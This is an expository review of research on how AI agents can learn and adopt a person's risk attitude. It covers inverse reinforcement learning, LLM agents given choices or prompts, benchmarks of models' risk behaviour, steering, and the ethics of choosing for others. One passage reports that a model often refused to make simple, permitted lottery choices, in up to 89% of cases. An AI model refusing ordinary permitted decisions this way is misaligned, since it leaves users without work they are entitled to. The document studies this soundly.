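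Even when two explanations fit all of a person's behaviour, the choice between them matters because an agent uses her preferences to decide what to do for her. It would get money for her under one explanation and get rid of it under the other. By contrast, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories in physics make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which we use.

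Armstrong and Mindermann think inference may still be possible. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. A program given a few such assumptions might be able to infer the rest from data.

Modest assumptions can rule out two of the explanations for the refused gamble. If people prefer more money to less, the agent can reject the reversed explanation. If they rarely make the same slip five times running, it can reject the slip after enough repetitions. The remaining explanations are a curved utility function and pessimism about the odds. The agent could choose the curved utility function by assuming that people treat a 50% chance as 50%, but the Allais choices and the research on probability weighting put that assumption in doubt. From the modest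 assumptions alone, the agent can conclude that she likes money and avoids risk, but it can't tell whether her caution belongs in the utility function.

Researchers can use a more accurate model of choice instead of assuming that people treat probabilities correctly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that they can add known biases by hand or have the program learn the model from data. Lazzati and Metelli note that learning the model requires a lot of observed behaviour, possibly from several environments, and doesn't yield a separate utility function that an agent could apply elsewhere.

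### Learning the curve when the rewards are known

Suppose the agent knows the rewards and the odds, and that the person maximizes expected utility. It still learns little from one situation. If she takes a sure £100 over a 50% chance of £300, her r could equally well be 0.4 or 0.6. If the sure sum were £60, she would gamble with an r of 0.4, because the gamble would be worth about £94 to her, but with an r of 0.6 she would value it at about £53 and take the £60.

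Lazzati and Metelli prove that the same thing can happen in longer decision problems. Two utility functions can both explain everything a person does in one environment and still have no optimal behaviour in common in another, even if the environments differ only in their odds or only in their rewards. They also prove that a program could identify a person's utility function exactly if it knew all of her optimal behaviour in every possible environment. No real program will have this much data, but the result suggests that an agent should observe someone in varied situations rather than just for a long time in the same one.

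The positive result assumes that there is a utility function to find. No utility function fits Beth's choices in every environment, though one might fit those she made in the few environments where an agent had observed her.

Lazzati and Metelli tried their model on 15 members of their lab, who said what they would do in a game of five moves. The player starts on the second of four levels. Staying put pays €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level. The player can instead take double that payment, usually with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level, or give up the payment for a one-in-three chance of moving up a level.

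Ten of the 15 participants made choices that depended on how much they had already won. The standard models can't explain this, because in them choices depend only on the current level and the number of moves left. Someone with a curved utility function for total winnings could choose this way, since she might risk €50 more readily if she already had €1,000. But so could someone who judges gains and losses from a reference point, so the result doesn't show that the participants were maximizing expected utility.

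The researchers then compared four utility functions. For each one, they calculated the highest expected utility a player could achieve and how far each participant's choices fell short of it. One of the four was the participant's own function, elicited by the probability-equivalent method with eight questions about sums from €10 to €2,000.

| Utility function | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square of the total (risk seeking) | 45% |
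| Straight line (risk neutral) | 28% |
| The participant's own elicited function | 22% |
| Square root of the total (risk averse) | 13% |

The shortfalls are percentages of utility, which favours curves that flatten out, so the square root's smaller shortfall may not mean that it describes people better than their own answers do. A player who gets a sure €72 when she could have had a sure €100 falls 28% short by the straight line, 15% by the square root and 48% by the square, although no risk is involved. These figures are close to the ones in the table, so the ranking of the three fixed curves may have little to do with anyone's attitude to risk. The 22% shortfall for the elicited functions is also hard to interpret, because those functions differ in shape from person to person.

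Lazzati and Metelli suggest two other reasons why the elicited functions did worse than the square root. People may be unable to carry their attitude towards single gambles over to a series of five decisions, and the square root may suit this game but do worse elsewhere. The first would be a serious problem for elicited utility, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of the measure.

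Two participants played within about 1% of the optimum under all four utility functions, which ranged from strongly risk seeking to risk averse. An agent watching them could not have told which function to use.

### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

No model describes a person's choices exactly, so it matters how much harm a small error in the model does. Skalse and Abate studied this mathematically, measuring the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all possible behaviour in the same order. Two reward functions at a distance of 0.5 are almost unrelated.

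Their results show that if the program is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or the odds, it is not guaranteed to find rewards within 0.5 of the true ones. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so a program is unlikely to have exactly the right rate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a less demanding test, which requires only that the same behaviour be best under the learned rewards as under the true ones.

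A small error about someone's beliefs can cause a large loss. Suppose she believes that she has a 51% chance of winning a bet. Winning is worth 49 units to her and losing takes away 51, so the bet is worth nothing on average and she doesn't care whether she takes it. A program that assumes she believes the chance is 50% will infer that a win and a loss cancel out exactly. If winning were worth 4,900 units and losing took away 5,100, she still wouldn't care, and the program would draw the same conclusion. But if the chance really is 50%, she would lose 100 units on average on a bet that the program values at zero. We can make this loss as large as we like by scaling up the amounts, without changing her behaviour or the program's error about her belief.

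Skalse and Abate also show that almost identical behaviour can come from reward functions that are almost as far apart as possible. This matters because an agent sees only a sample of what someone does, so its estimate of her behaviour is always slightly wrong. In the simplest case, two people with very weak and opposite preferences both choose almost at random, and an agent that confuses them makes mistakes that neither cares about much. The bet is more worrying because the stakes can be high.

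Misjudging how noisy her choices are does no harm in this setting, because a program that assumes the wrong β in the Boltzmann model can compensate by multiplying all the rewards by a constant, which doesn't change their order. An analyst who fits a single r can't do this, because the formula has no such constant. Suppose someone takes the sure £100 over the 50% chance of £300 in 73% of repeated choices, and that we set the utility of nothing at 0 and of £300 at 1. With β at 10 her r comes out at about 0.54, and with β at 20 at about 0.46. The gamble is worth £68 to her under the first estimate and £84 under the second, so she would accept a sure £80 in its place only if the first is right.

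All these results concern what a program can guarantee in the worst case across a very wide range of reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the range might avoid some of the problems. Assuming constant relative risk aversion over prizes in pounds is a strict restriction of this kind. If someone with an r of 0.41 thinks that a 50% chance is 48%, an analyst who assumes she believes it is 50% will estimate her r at 0.44 from her certainty equivalent, so a small error about her beliefs leads to a small error in the result.

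But the restriction helps only if the person's true utility function is among those allowed, and many people do not have constant relative risk aversion. With a flexible function, small mistakes about the person's beliefs can cause large errors in the estimate. A rigid function gives a steadier estimate, but it may not match the person's actual risk attitude.

### Learning values and probability weights together

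A designer can also let the program learn how a person treats probabilities while it learns what she values. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this for robots that move among pedestrians in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*. Collisions are rare but very bad, so a user's treatment of small probabilities could greatly affect the result.

In their simulation, a robot chooses among seven moves, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers simulated each move 50 times in each scene and recorded five features of the result, including progress towards the goal, the closest distance to a pedestrian and the number of collisions. Simulated users then compared pairs of moves and chose one from each pair according to the Bradley–Terry model. Some users followed expected utility theory, and others followed prospect theory with either typical or exaggerated parameters.

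Tung and colleagues compared a learning program based on expected utility theory with one based on prospect theory, which estimated the user's values and her treatment of risk together. They measured each program's regret, which is how much value the user loses when the robot makes the move the program ranks highest instead of the one she prefers. For users who followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory program had much lower regret than the other program and improved steadily with more comparisons. For users who followed expected utility theory, the expected-utility program did better, because the prospect-theory program had to estimate parameters it didn't need.

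Under their weighting formula, with the typical parameter for losses, a user treats a 1% chance of a collision as if it were about 5.7%. A program that assumes she maximises expected utility would probably infer from her caution that collisions are nearly six times as bad as she thinks they are. In a crowded doorway with a 50% chance of bumping into someone, she would give that chance a weight of only 46%, but the robot would still use the inflated estimate of the harm and be far more cautious than she is.

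The results support separating values from attitudes to risk, but they are limited evidence of how well this works for people. The prospect-theory program had an advantage because it assumed the same theory that generated the answers. Tung and colleagues repeated each experiment only five times and leave tests with human users to future work. Real users' choices could fit neither theory, and then both programs would have the wrong model of choice.

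### Letting the program choose the questions

An agent that only watches people must learn from whatever situations come up, but one that can also ask questions can create the situations it would learn most from. In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) combine such questions with inverse reinforcement learning to infer a risk attitude, and then train an agent to act on it.

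They don't look for a utility curve. Money counts at face value, and a person's attitude to risk consists in how much weight she gives to different parts of the range of possible losses. One investor might care only about the average of the worst 10% of losses, and another about the distance between good and bad results. The program starts with a list of such attitudes, 19 in the main tests, and treats them all as equally likely. Each round then has three steps:

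1. The program takes the two attitudes that currently look most likely, and picks the question that best separates them. In a small share of rounds it picks a random pair instead, so that it doesn't overlook the others.
2. The person chooses between two portfolios.
3. The program raises the probability of every attitude that agrees with her choice, relative to those that disagree.

The program adjusts its estimate slowly in case she has made a mistake. With the setting Liu and colleagues use, one answer multiplies the odds between two competing attitudes by only about 1.22. If 100 questions all separate the same two attitudes and 60 of her answers agree with the true one, the other 40 cancel out 40 of those, and the remaining 20 bring the odds in its favour to about 55 to 1. If 90 in 100 answers agree, the odds pass 50 to 1 after about 25 questions.

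Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of the true attitude approaches 1 exponentially fast, provided that attitude is on the list and the person is always more likely than not to choose the option it favours. In their simulations, the program usually identified the right attitude within about 100 rounds, even when the simulated investor chose the favoured option only 60% of the time.

They also tested investors whose true attitude was not on the list. One cared about the average of the worst 5% of losses, and the program settled on the average of the worst 10%. Another cared about losses between the 60th and 90th percentiles, and the program settled on those between the 70th and 90th. These are close matches, but in the second case the program's confidence in the wrong attitude approached 100%, so an agent could not tell from this confidence that the true attitude was missing from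 the list.

The more serious limitation is that the method allows only for random mistakes. A careless person's mistakes cancel out over many rounds, but if she consistently misreads one type of question, she will choose against her own attitude more than half the time on those questions, and asking more of them will strengthen the wrong conclusion. In Liu and colleagues' example, she has to compare two portfolios, each described by losses at 11 points from best to worst. Oprea's experiments suggest that people may make systematic mistakes with much simpler options.

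The program would also misdescribe Ann, whose caution comes from a curved utility function. Since it counts money at face value, it could only explain her caution by giving her a set of weights she doesn't have. A designer could add utility curves to the candidates and have the program ask about lotteries for which Ann and Beth give different answers, like the even chance of £400 or £100.

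## Language-model agents given a person's choices or instructions

Fitting a utility function requires options described by numbers. A language model can also read words, so a designer could instead give the model either a record of the person's choices or her own description of what she wants. Ellis and Huang compared these two inputs with real money at stake.

### Thirteen choices or a written prompt

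The 267 participants, all adults in the United States, first chose between lotteries in 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy because one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average. Five were hard because the average payoffs were closer or there were more outcomes to compare. The other six could reveal the Allais choices and related patterns.

Each participant then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for her. She had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at her earlier choices. She then made 13 choices between new lotteries of the same kinds. Her bonus could depend on her own choices or on an agent's, so she had a reason to write a good prompt. She didn't know that the researchers would score the agents against her new choices, so she had no reason to make those choices fit her prompt.

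The agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic. One received only the person's first 13 choices, another received only her prompt, and a third received no information about her. Ellis and Huang also fitted the constant relative risk aversion form to each person's first 13 choices and used the estimated r to predict her new choices.

| Basis for the prediction | New choices matched |
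|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written prompt | 71% |
| Her first 13 choices, read by Claude | 74% |
| Her first 13 choices, reduced to an r | 75% |

An agent that knew nothing about the person matched 8.5 of her 13 new choices on average, and an agent given her whole record of earlier choices matched only about one more. Easy pairs raise these averages. The agent given her record matched 99% of her choices on easy pairs, but only 70% on Allais-type pairs and 69% on hard ones.

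But no agent could have scored 100%, because people don't always choose the same way twice. In Richard's experiment in Moldova, perfect knowledge of people's preferences would have matched only about 82% of their choices. If that figure is roughly right here too, the 13 choices took the agent about half the way from knowing nothing about a person to knowing everything that could be known. (The easy pairs probably put the real ceiling somewhat higher.)

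The fitted formula is encouraging for defenders of elicited utility. With one number per person, it predicted each person's choices as well as a leading language model did, and a designer can inspect and change that number. A version based on prospect theory did about equally well.

But Claude and the formula made the same prediction only 80% of the time. Each question had two options, so whenever they disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Given their match rates, both were right about 81% of the time when they agreed, and each was right about half the time when they disagreed. An agent that ran both could treat a disagreement as a sign that it doesn't know what the person wants.

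With only two of the person's hard choices, or two Allais-type ones, Claude also did as well as the agent that had her prompt. With two easy choices, it matched 68%. Further choices helped, but each helped less than the one before.

### Why the prompts did worse

Written instructions can carry as much information as choices. Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt for each person from her first 13 choices, following the same directions the participants had. An agent given these prompts matched 73% of the new choices, statistically indistinguishable from the 74% matched by an agent given the choices themselves.

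So the problem lies mostly in what people write. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, and Claude's averaged 1,546. People used words like "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did. An agent can't tell from an instruction such as "play safe unless there's a good chance of winning" whether 50% is a good chance, or whether a £300 prize justifies risking a sure £100.

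Some people write better instructions than others. The agent given a participant's choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent given the participant's prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The advantage of choices was smaller among people who were more patient and more comfortable with AI. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), whose experiment Ellis and Huang cite, also found that people differ greatly in how well they can state their preferences to an agent, and that these differences affected the economic results when agents acted for them. Two people who want the same thing could therefore end up with different amounts of money because one writes clearer prompts. Lottery questions have many faults, but answering them depends less on writing skill.

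Prompts worked worst for people whose choices departed most from expected utility theory. Ellis and Huang counted how many of four Allais-type patterns each person showed in the first 13 choices. A quarter of people showed none, and for them the prompt worked about as well as the choices. Each additional pattern lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for the agent given the prompt and by 2.6 points for the agent given the choices.

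Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more to explain. Someone who follows expected utility theory only has to describe how she values money, but someone who also weights probabilities unevenly has to describe that too, and she may not know she does it. Careless choosing could also be part of the reason, since it can produce the same patterns and would make a person harder to predict from any kind of information.

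Letting people decide which kind of agent to use may not avoid the problem. Participants made this decision, which could affect their bonus. Excluding those for whom the two agents tied, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than chance. Since 82% picked an agent they expected to be at least as accurate as the other, those who chose wrongly were mostly mistaken about the agents' accuracy rather than knowingly giving up accuracy for control. A person's willingness to hand over a decision is therefore weak evidence that the agent represents her preferences accurately.

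The main results were similar when Ellis and Huang reran the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with two exceptions. Prompts written by GPT led to a match rate of only 71%, no better than people's own prompts. When GPT read Claude's prompts instead, the match rate was 74%, so the problem was how GPT wrote prompts, not how well it could follow a good one.

The other exception concerns agents that had both the person's choices and her prompt. When the two favored different options, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT 49%. Ellis and Huang connect this with differences in how the companies train their models, though they didn't test that explanation. For Claude, such conflicts arose in about a quarter of cases, and the match rates imply that the prompt matched the person's choice in only about 44% of them, so relying on the prompt to predict her was a mistake.

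### Matching a person and serving her

Following a person's instruction might be the right way to treat her even when it lowers the agent's match rate with her choices. Suppose she writes "always take the higher average payment" and then turns down several gambles that pay more on average. An agent that follows her instruction will fail to match each of those refusals. Perhaps the instruction is what she wants on reflection and her refusals were lapses. Or perhaps she wrote down something that sounded sensible, and found out what she could live with only when she had to choose. Scoring the agent by its match rate treats her choices as right whenever they conflict with her instruction.

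People don't always take that view. When Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants made choices that broke a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices far more often than they dropped the rule. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it may be unclear what a person truly prefers when her statements and choices diverge. They didn't show participants these conflicts and ask them whether they would keep the statement or the choice, so their experiment can't establish whether Claude or GPT gives prompts the right amount of weight.

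The match rate also treats all mismatches alike, whatever they cost. Two agents might each match 12 of a person's 13 choices. In the choice each gets wrong, she would have taken a sure £100, but one agent takes a gamble worth £99 to her and the other takes a gamble worth £50 to her. By her own standards, the first error costs her £1 and the second £50, but both agents score 92%.

An agent also scores higher for copying the person's mistakes, so the experiment is better evidence about how much an agent can learn about someone than about how well it would manage her money.

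### Which preferences a model can learn

Researchers know exactly what simulated people want because they decide it in advance. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) created simulated customers who spend a budget of 100 on two assets. There are two equally likely situations, and each asset pays out in a different one. The prices change from round to round. Spending everything on the cheaper asset gives the highest average payment, while buying equal amounts of both removes all the risk.

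Each customer values a purchase by the formula

value = w × u(larger payment) + (1 − w) × u(smaller payment), with w = 1/(2 + d)

Here u is the constant relative risk aversion form, with r between 0.2 and 0.95, and d measures disappointment aversion. When d is 0, both payments get a weight of one half and the customer follows expected utility theory. When d is 0.9, the larger payment gets a weight of only 0.34. When the chances are equal, this is Buchak's formula with R(0.5) = w. Beth, who gives a 50% chance a weight of 25%, would have a d of 2, which is outside the range Kim and colleagues tested. Still, their experiment shows whether a language model can distinguish customers like Ann, whose caution comes from the curve of u, from customers more like Beth.

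The choices contain enough information to do this. A customer with a positive d buys equal amounts of the two assets unless one costs more than 1 + d times as much as the other, whereas a customer whose d is 0 always buys at least slightly more of the cheaper one.

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 up to 125 past purchases and asked it to recommend purchases at 25 new sets of prices. For a customer close to the typical person in earlier experiments (r = 0.45, d = 0.1), five past purchases brought the recommendations within about 5% of the ideal ones, and another 120 did not improve them further.

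To see what GPT-5 had learned, the researchers fitted the same formula to its recommendations. For this customer, the estimates of r moved towards the true value as the history grew, but the estimates of d stayed at about 0. GPT-5 also learned r much better than d for the other customers, especially when r was high. It treated customers a little like Beth as if they were all like Ann. With no purchases to learn from, it recommended whatever paid most on average.

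Google's Gemini improved most for customers with high disappointment aversion, while Claude learned both r and d across most of the range. Three standard machine-learning methods, all far simpler than a language model, improved for nearly every kind of customer, so a lack of information in the data did not cause GPT-5's difficulty with d.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Kim and colleagues mainly report how much each model improved between 5 and 125 purchases, so a model that had already learned a customer's preferences from five purchases can look like one that never learned them. The simulated customers also never make mistakes, which helps any method that copies patterns in the data. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, real people gave Claude 13 inconsistent choices, and no method predicted better than a formula with r alone. A second parameter may be worth having only when an agent can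 learn from a long record with few mistakes.

### The attitude a model starts with

A model follows its own default wherever a person's choices and instructions leave a question open. Buchanan and Foster's twelve models were all risk averse, but none was among the leading models of late 2026. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones. Each model chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results, and the researchers varied the sure amount to find the model's certainty equivalent.

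In one set of questions, the gamble paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its average payment, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how far each model's certainty equivalent fell below that average, and the r this implies under constant relative risk aversion.

| Model | Shortfall at $10 | Implied r | Shortfall at $10 million | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 0.7 | 24% | 1.9 |
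| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | 0.4 | about 15% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | 0.4 | about 15% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0 | about 8% | 0.6 |

Under the formula, the percentage should be the same at every stake, so no single r describes any of these four models. A designer who tested one of them with small sums and then put it in charge of a pension would get a more cautious agent than the test suggested.

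Two smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake. But Qwen3 8B was risk averse in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task, so a model's measured attitude to risk can depend on the method, as a person's does.

Mikaelson and colleagues also asked the models to choose for different beneficiaries, using a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens that had no stated value. Some models were more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent 1.8 tokens lower when choosing for a person, and Claude Opus 5's was 1.1 tokens lower. Four of the nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no such difference. The researchers told the models to estimate what the person would want but gave them no information about her, so the models had to rely on their general picture of people. That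 picture includes caution for some models but seems not to affect the choices of others.

The researchers then replaced the abstract gambles with 13 realistic situations, such as choosing a crop variety or a fund for teachers' pensions. Most models still chose the option with the higher average. The main exception was Claude Opus 5, which was strongly risk averse in six of the 13. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious in the pension case.

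In one answer about the pension fund, Opus 5 explained its caution by noting that the fund owes its members fixed sums. A shortfall would mean cuts to pensions or higher contributions, while a surplus would bring only modest benefits. The extra money would do less good than the missing money would do harm, so this is caution about money rather than about value itself. A model that compares only average returns ignores this difference, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models increasingly compare only averages. They had two other models classify the written explanations. Among choices that maximized the average, the share of explanations that ignored the details of the situation rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Written explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but the models' choices moved in the same direction.

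These models are predictable because they tend to compute averages. On the token gamble, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6 gave nearly the same answers however the researchers worded the question, but Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted by as much as 1.5 tokens, depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. It refused 69% of the questions where it had to choose tokens for a person. In a situation about an AI system's own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did.

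None of the choices had real consequences, and all the gambles had equal odds, so these results don't show how the models treat small chances of large losses. Even so, a person who gives a vague instruction could get an agent that ignores risk, avoids it, or declines to decide, depending on which current product they use.

### Setting a model's attitude deliberately

The easiest way to change a model's attitude to risk is to tell it how cautious to be. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave several small open models a 13-question test of risk tolerance that financial planners use. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 25.6 with a neutral prompt, 42.2 with one that encouraged risk and 14.7 with one that encouraged caution.

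Such prompts clearly work, but they are imprecise. A person whose r is 0.41 can't specify that value by writing "be careful". Wang and colleagues therefore tried to convey a particular utility function by example. They put up to 40 choices based on that function into the prompt and tested the models on new lotteries. Adding more examples did not make the models follow the function more closely.

This seems to contradict Ellis and Huang, who found that two choices were enough to improve Claude's predictions. The most likely reason is that Claude Opus 4.5 is much more capable than the models Wang and colleagues tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and that it reasoned before it answered. The tasks also differed, since Ellis and Huang chose their lotteries to be informative and Wang and colleagues generated theirs at random.

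Retraining worked much better. Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to each question, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They used the target utility function to pick the preferred answer. They trained six models on each of six targets, including functions with an r of 1, 0.71 and −5 (strongly risk seeking) and one from prospect theory. On new lotteries, the retrained models matched the target's choices 85% to 98% of the time. Because those choices included some random errors, even the target function would have scored between 94% and just under 100%.

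The training carried over to lotteries with four options instead of two, though agreement fell to between 71% and 94%. It carried over less well to other parts of life. On a questionnaire about risky behaviour, the retrained models differed much more in their attitudes to financial risk than in their attitudes to risks in health, recreation, ethics and social life. That might suit a person who is bold with money and careful with her health, but an agent retrained on her lottery answers would still be using a default attitude to health risks that nobody chose.

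Retraining can give a model the right average attitude to risk but also make it easier to sway with an irrelevant option. Buchanan and Foster got close to both of their chosen penalties on spread, and the retrained model became less likely to favour one of two identical portfolios because of its label. But when they trained it towards the more cautious target, adding a plainly worse third portfolio disturbed its preference between the other two more than before. Its score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, on a scale where 1 means no disturbance.

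A designer who has no record of a person's choices might try to infer her attitude to risk from a description of her. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested this with 400 fictional profiles of about 125 words each, half of them of men and half of women. When they asked Llama 3 8B what kind of investor each person was, it called 94.5% of the women risk averse but only 24.5% of the men. Women are more risk averse than men on average in many studies, but a gap this wide suggests that the model relied mostly on gender, and an agent built this way would be too cautious for a woman who is willing to take risks.

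The profiles made much less difference when the same model chose between lotteries and sure amounts on each person's behalf. The fitted parameters of prospect theory were nearly the same for men and women. The weight on losses, which is below 1 when losses count for less than gains, was 0.37 for the youngest group and 0.57 for the oldest, but Liu and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or age. They then retrained the model on statements about risk that suited each profile, using the model's own earlier classifications as labels. This moved its lottery choices in the right direction, but not far enough. For profiles of people who are cautious about both gains and losses, the weight on losses rose from 0.32 to 0.55, still well below the typical person's weight of about 2.25.

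It is also possible to adjust a model without retraining it, by changing the numbers that pass between its layers while it works. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, did this with Google's Gemma 2 9B in four steps:

1. The model chose between two gambles over $0, $50 and $100. The researchers kept the winner, replaced the loser with a random new gamble and repeated this 3,000 times. How often the model's choices led to each kind of gamble showed how much it liked that kind.
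2. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity while it judged how attractive each gamble was.
3. They used regression to find the combination of activity that best predicted the model's liking for a gamble. This combination is called a steering vector.
4. They added a multiple of the vector to the model's activity as it faced new choices. Positive multiples were meant to make it bolder, and negative ones more cautious.

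They tested the vector on four choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000. It shifted the model's choices in both directions as intended, for losses as well as gains. A vector based on certainty equivalents also worked, but one made by contrasting the model's activity for words about risk and words about safety had little effect. These results are some evidence for basing the adjustment on choices, which is also how analysts have traditionally measured attitudes to risk.

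Steering could suit an agent that serves many people, because one model could use a different multiple for each. But the multiples, which ran from −900 to +900, have no meaning outside that model. To serve someone with an r of 0.41, a designer would have to try different multiples until the model's certainty equivalents matched that person's, and then check that they still matched for other kinds of gambles.

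Tests with lotteries may not be enough for that check. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) instructed models to act as people with 24 sets of priorities, such as their own gain, other people's gain or the environment. They measured the models' preferences with 15 standard tests, then observed the models in three games about contributing to or using up a shared resource. The preferences measured in the tests did not consistently predict the models' choices in the games, but estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others.

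Attitudes to risk may carry over no better than these preferences about other people and the environment. Avşar and colleagues found that human engineers' questionnaire answers about risk added almost nothing to predictions of their design decisions. A designer who wants an agent to invest with a client's attitude to risk should therefore test the agent on investments of the size and kind it will actually make, not only on the lotteries used to set it up.

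## Whether the agent should adopt the person's risk attitude

A person may be free to make cautious choices in her own life without everyone who acts for her having to be as cautious on her behalf. So even if an agent knows exactly what her attitude to risk is, and she stands by it on reflection, the agent needs a further reason to adopt it.

Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) discusses a patient with two possible treatments. One will certainly shorten her life by 2 years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise won't shorten it at all. Every year is worth the same to her. She would lose 1.8 years on average with the risky treatment, so she would choose it if she were risk-neutral, but many people would rather lose the 2 years. Someone with Beth's attitude, who gives a 90% chance of avoiding the loss a weight of only 81%, would find the risky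 treatment as bad as a certain loss of 3.4 years. If the patient is unconscious and somebody else has to choose, should they choose as she would?

### Three positions on choosing for someone else

Thoma sets out three answers. On the deferential view, whoever decides should use the patient's attitude if they know it, and otherwise their best guess after taking reasonable steps to find out. On the permissive view, they may use any attitude that a rational person could have, including their own. On the required view, one particular attitude is right for choices on behalf of others, whatever the patient's own attitude. It might be risk neutrality, or the most cautious reasonable attitude.

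The case for elicited utility depends on the deferential view. If the permissive view is right, an agent may follow the person's risk attitude but does nothing wrong by following another. If the required view is right, the agent still has to learn what she values, but not her attitude to risk.

Health policy often follows the required view. Health economists measure outcomes in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. They usually assess how bad a state of health is by asking people questions that don't mention risk, and then favour whatever produces the most quality-adjusted years on average. This makes them risk neutral on behalf of every patient, including those who would rather lose 2 years for certain than take a gamble that loses fewer years on average.

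The permissive view is harder to apply to software than to a doctor. A doctor has her own risk attitude, but letting an agent use its own means letting its developer, or chance, determine what that attitude is.

### How people choose for one another

Appeals to intuition haven't settled the matter. Thoma quotes Buchak's view that "we take ourselves to be required to defer" to a patient's attitude. She also quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who finds it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, even if they are fully informed and ideally rational. If most people shared one of these intuitions, their choices for others might reflect it.

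Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. Overall, people took about as much risk for others as for themselves, with a difference of 0.009 standard deviations. But they took about 0.3 standard deviations less risk for others in medical decisions, and about 0.57 more in decisions about relationships, such as whether to ask someone out.

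The financial studies found no overall difference between the risks people took with their own money and with other people's. When only losses were at stake, people took less risk with other people's money, and when only gains were at stake they took slightly more, though the second result was borderline. People usually seek risk when facing losses and avoid it when facing gains, so both shifts bring them closer to risk neutrality. But nearly all the financial studies used small sums, and the medical and relationship decisions were hypothetical.

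Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four experiments with 1,337 working people in Norway and found no consistent difference in any group between the risks people took for themselves and for others. In one experiment, 271 financial advisers, who make decisions for others every day, considered a pension investment for either themselves or a client. That experiment was too small to detect a difference much below a third of a standard deviation. In all four experiments, people took more risk when the same outcomes were presented as losses rather than gains, so an agent designed to copy human advisers would copy this effect too.

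These comparisons don't show whether anyone was deferring. A cautious person who defers to a bold friend takes more risk for the friend than for herself, and a bold person who defers to a cautious friend takes less, so the average difference could be zero even if everybody deferred. Another meta-analysis, Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), comes closer to testing for deference. In a passage that Thoma quotes, they report that people's predictions of what others would choose are "relatively unrelated" to the choices people make for those others.

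So people don't seem to follow a strong rule of deference. Thoma observes that people regularly fail in their obligations unless the permissive view is right. This is a weak argument for the permissive view, since people do regularly fail in their obligations, but it means that a defender of deference can't just appeal to common practice.

### Acting in someone's place

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that whether an agent should adopt its user's risk attitude depends on what the agent is for. Some agents represent their users, as a lawyer or a personal assistant does. They speak for the user, and other people treat their actions as the user's own. Other agents are tools for getting good results. Clatterbuck and colleagues don't count doctors or travel agents as representatives, and a patient who wants to get well doesn't need a doctor who behaves as she would.

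An agent that represents someone has a duty to portray that person faithfully, which is a reason to adopt the person's risk attitude. Suppose an assistant arranges meetings for someone who always leaves plenty of time. If it promises a client that she will be there 40 minutes after her flight lands, the client gets a false idea of how she works, and she has to apologise if the flight is late.

If the agent is a tool, its developer can set its risk attitude to whatever works best or offer a few versions. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to a workplace pension, where experts design conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios and savers pick one. None of the three holds only stocks or only bonds, no matter how much or how little risk a saver wants to take.

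The contrast is useful, but one agent can play both roles. The same assistant may write to a client and book a flight, but it speaks for its user only in the letter. Also, the aim of portraying the user faithfully is a reason to defer to her risk attitude only when other people see the decision and take it for hers. If a cautious person's pension fund holds more shares than she would have picked, nobody gets a false impression of her as a result.

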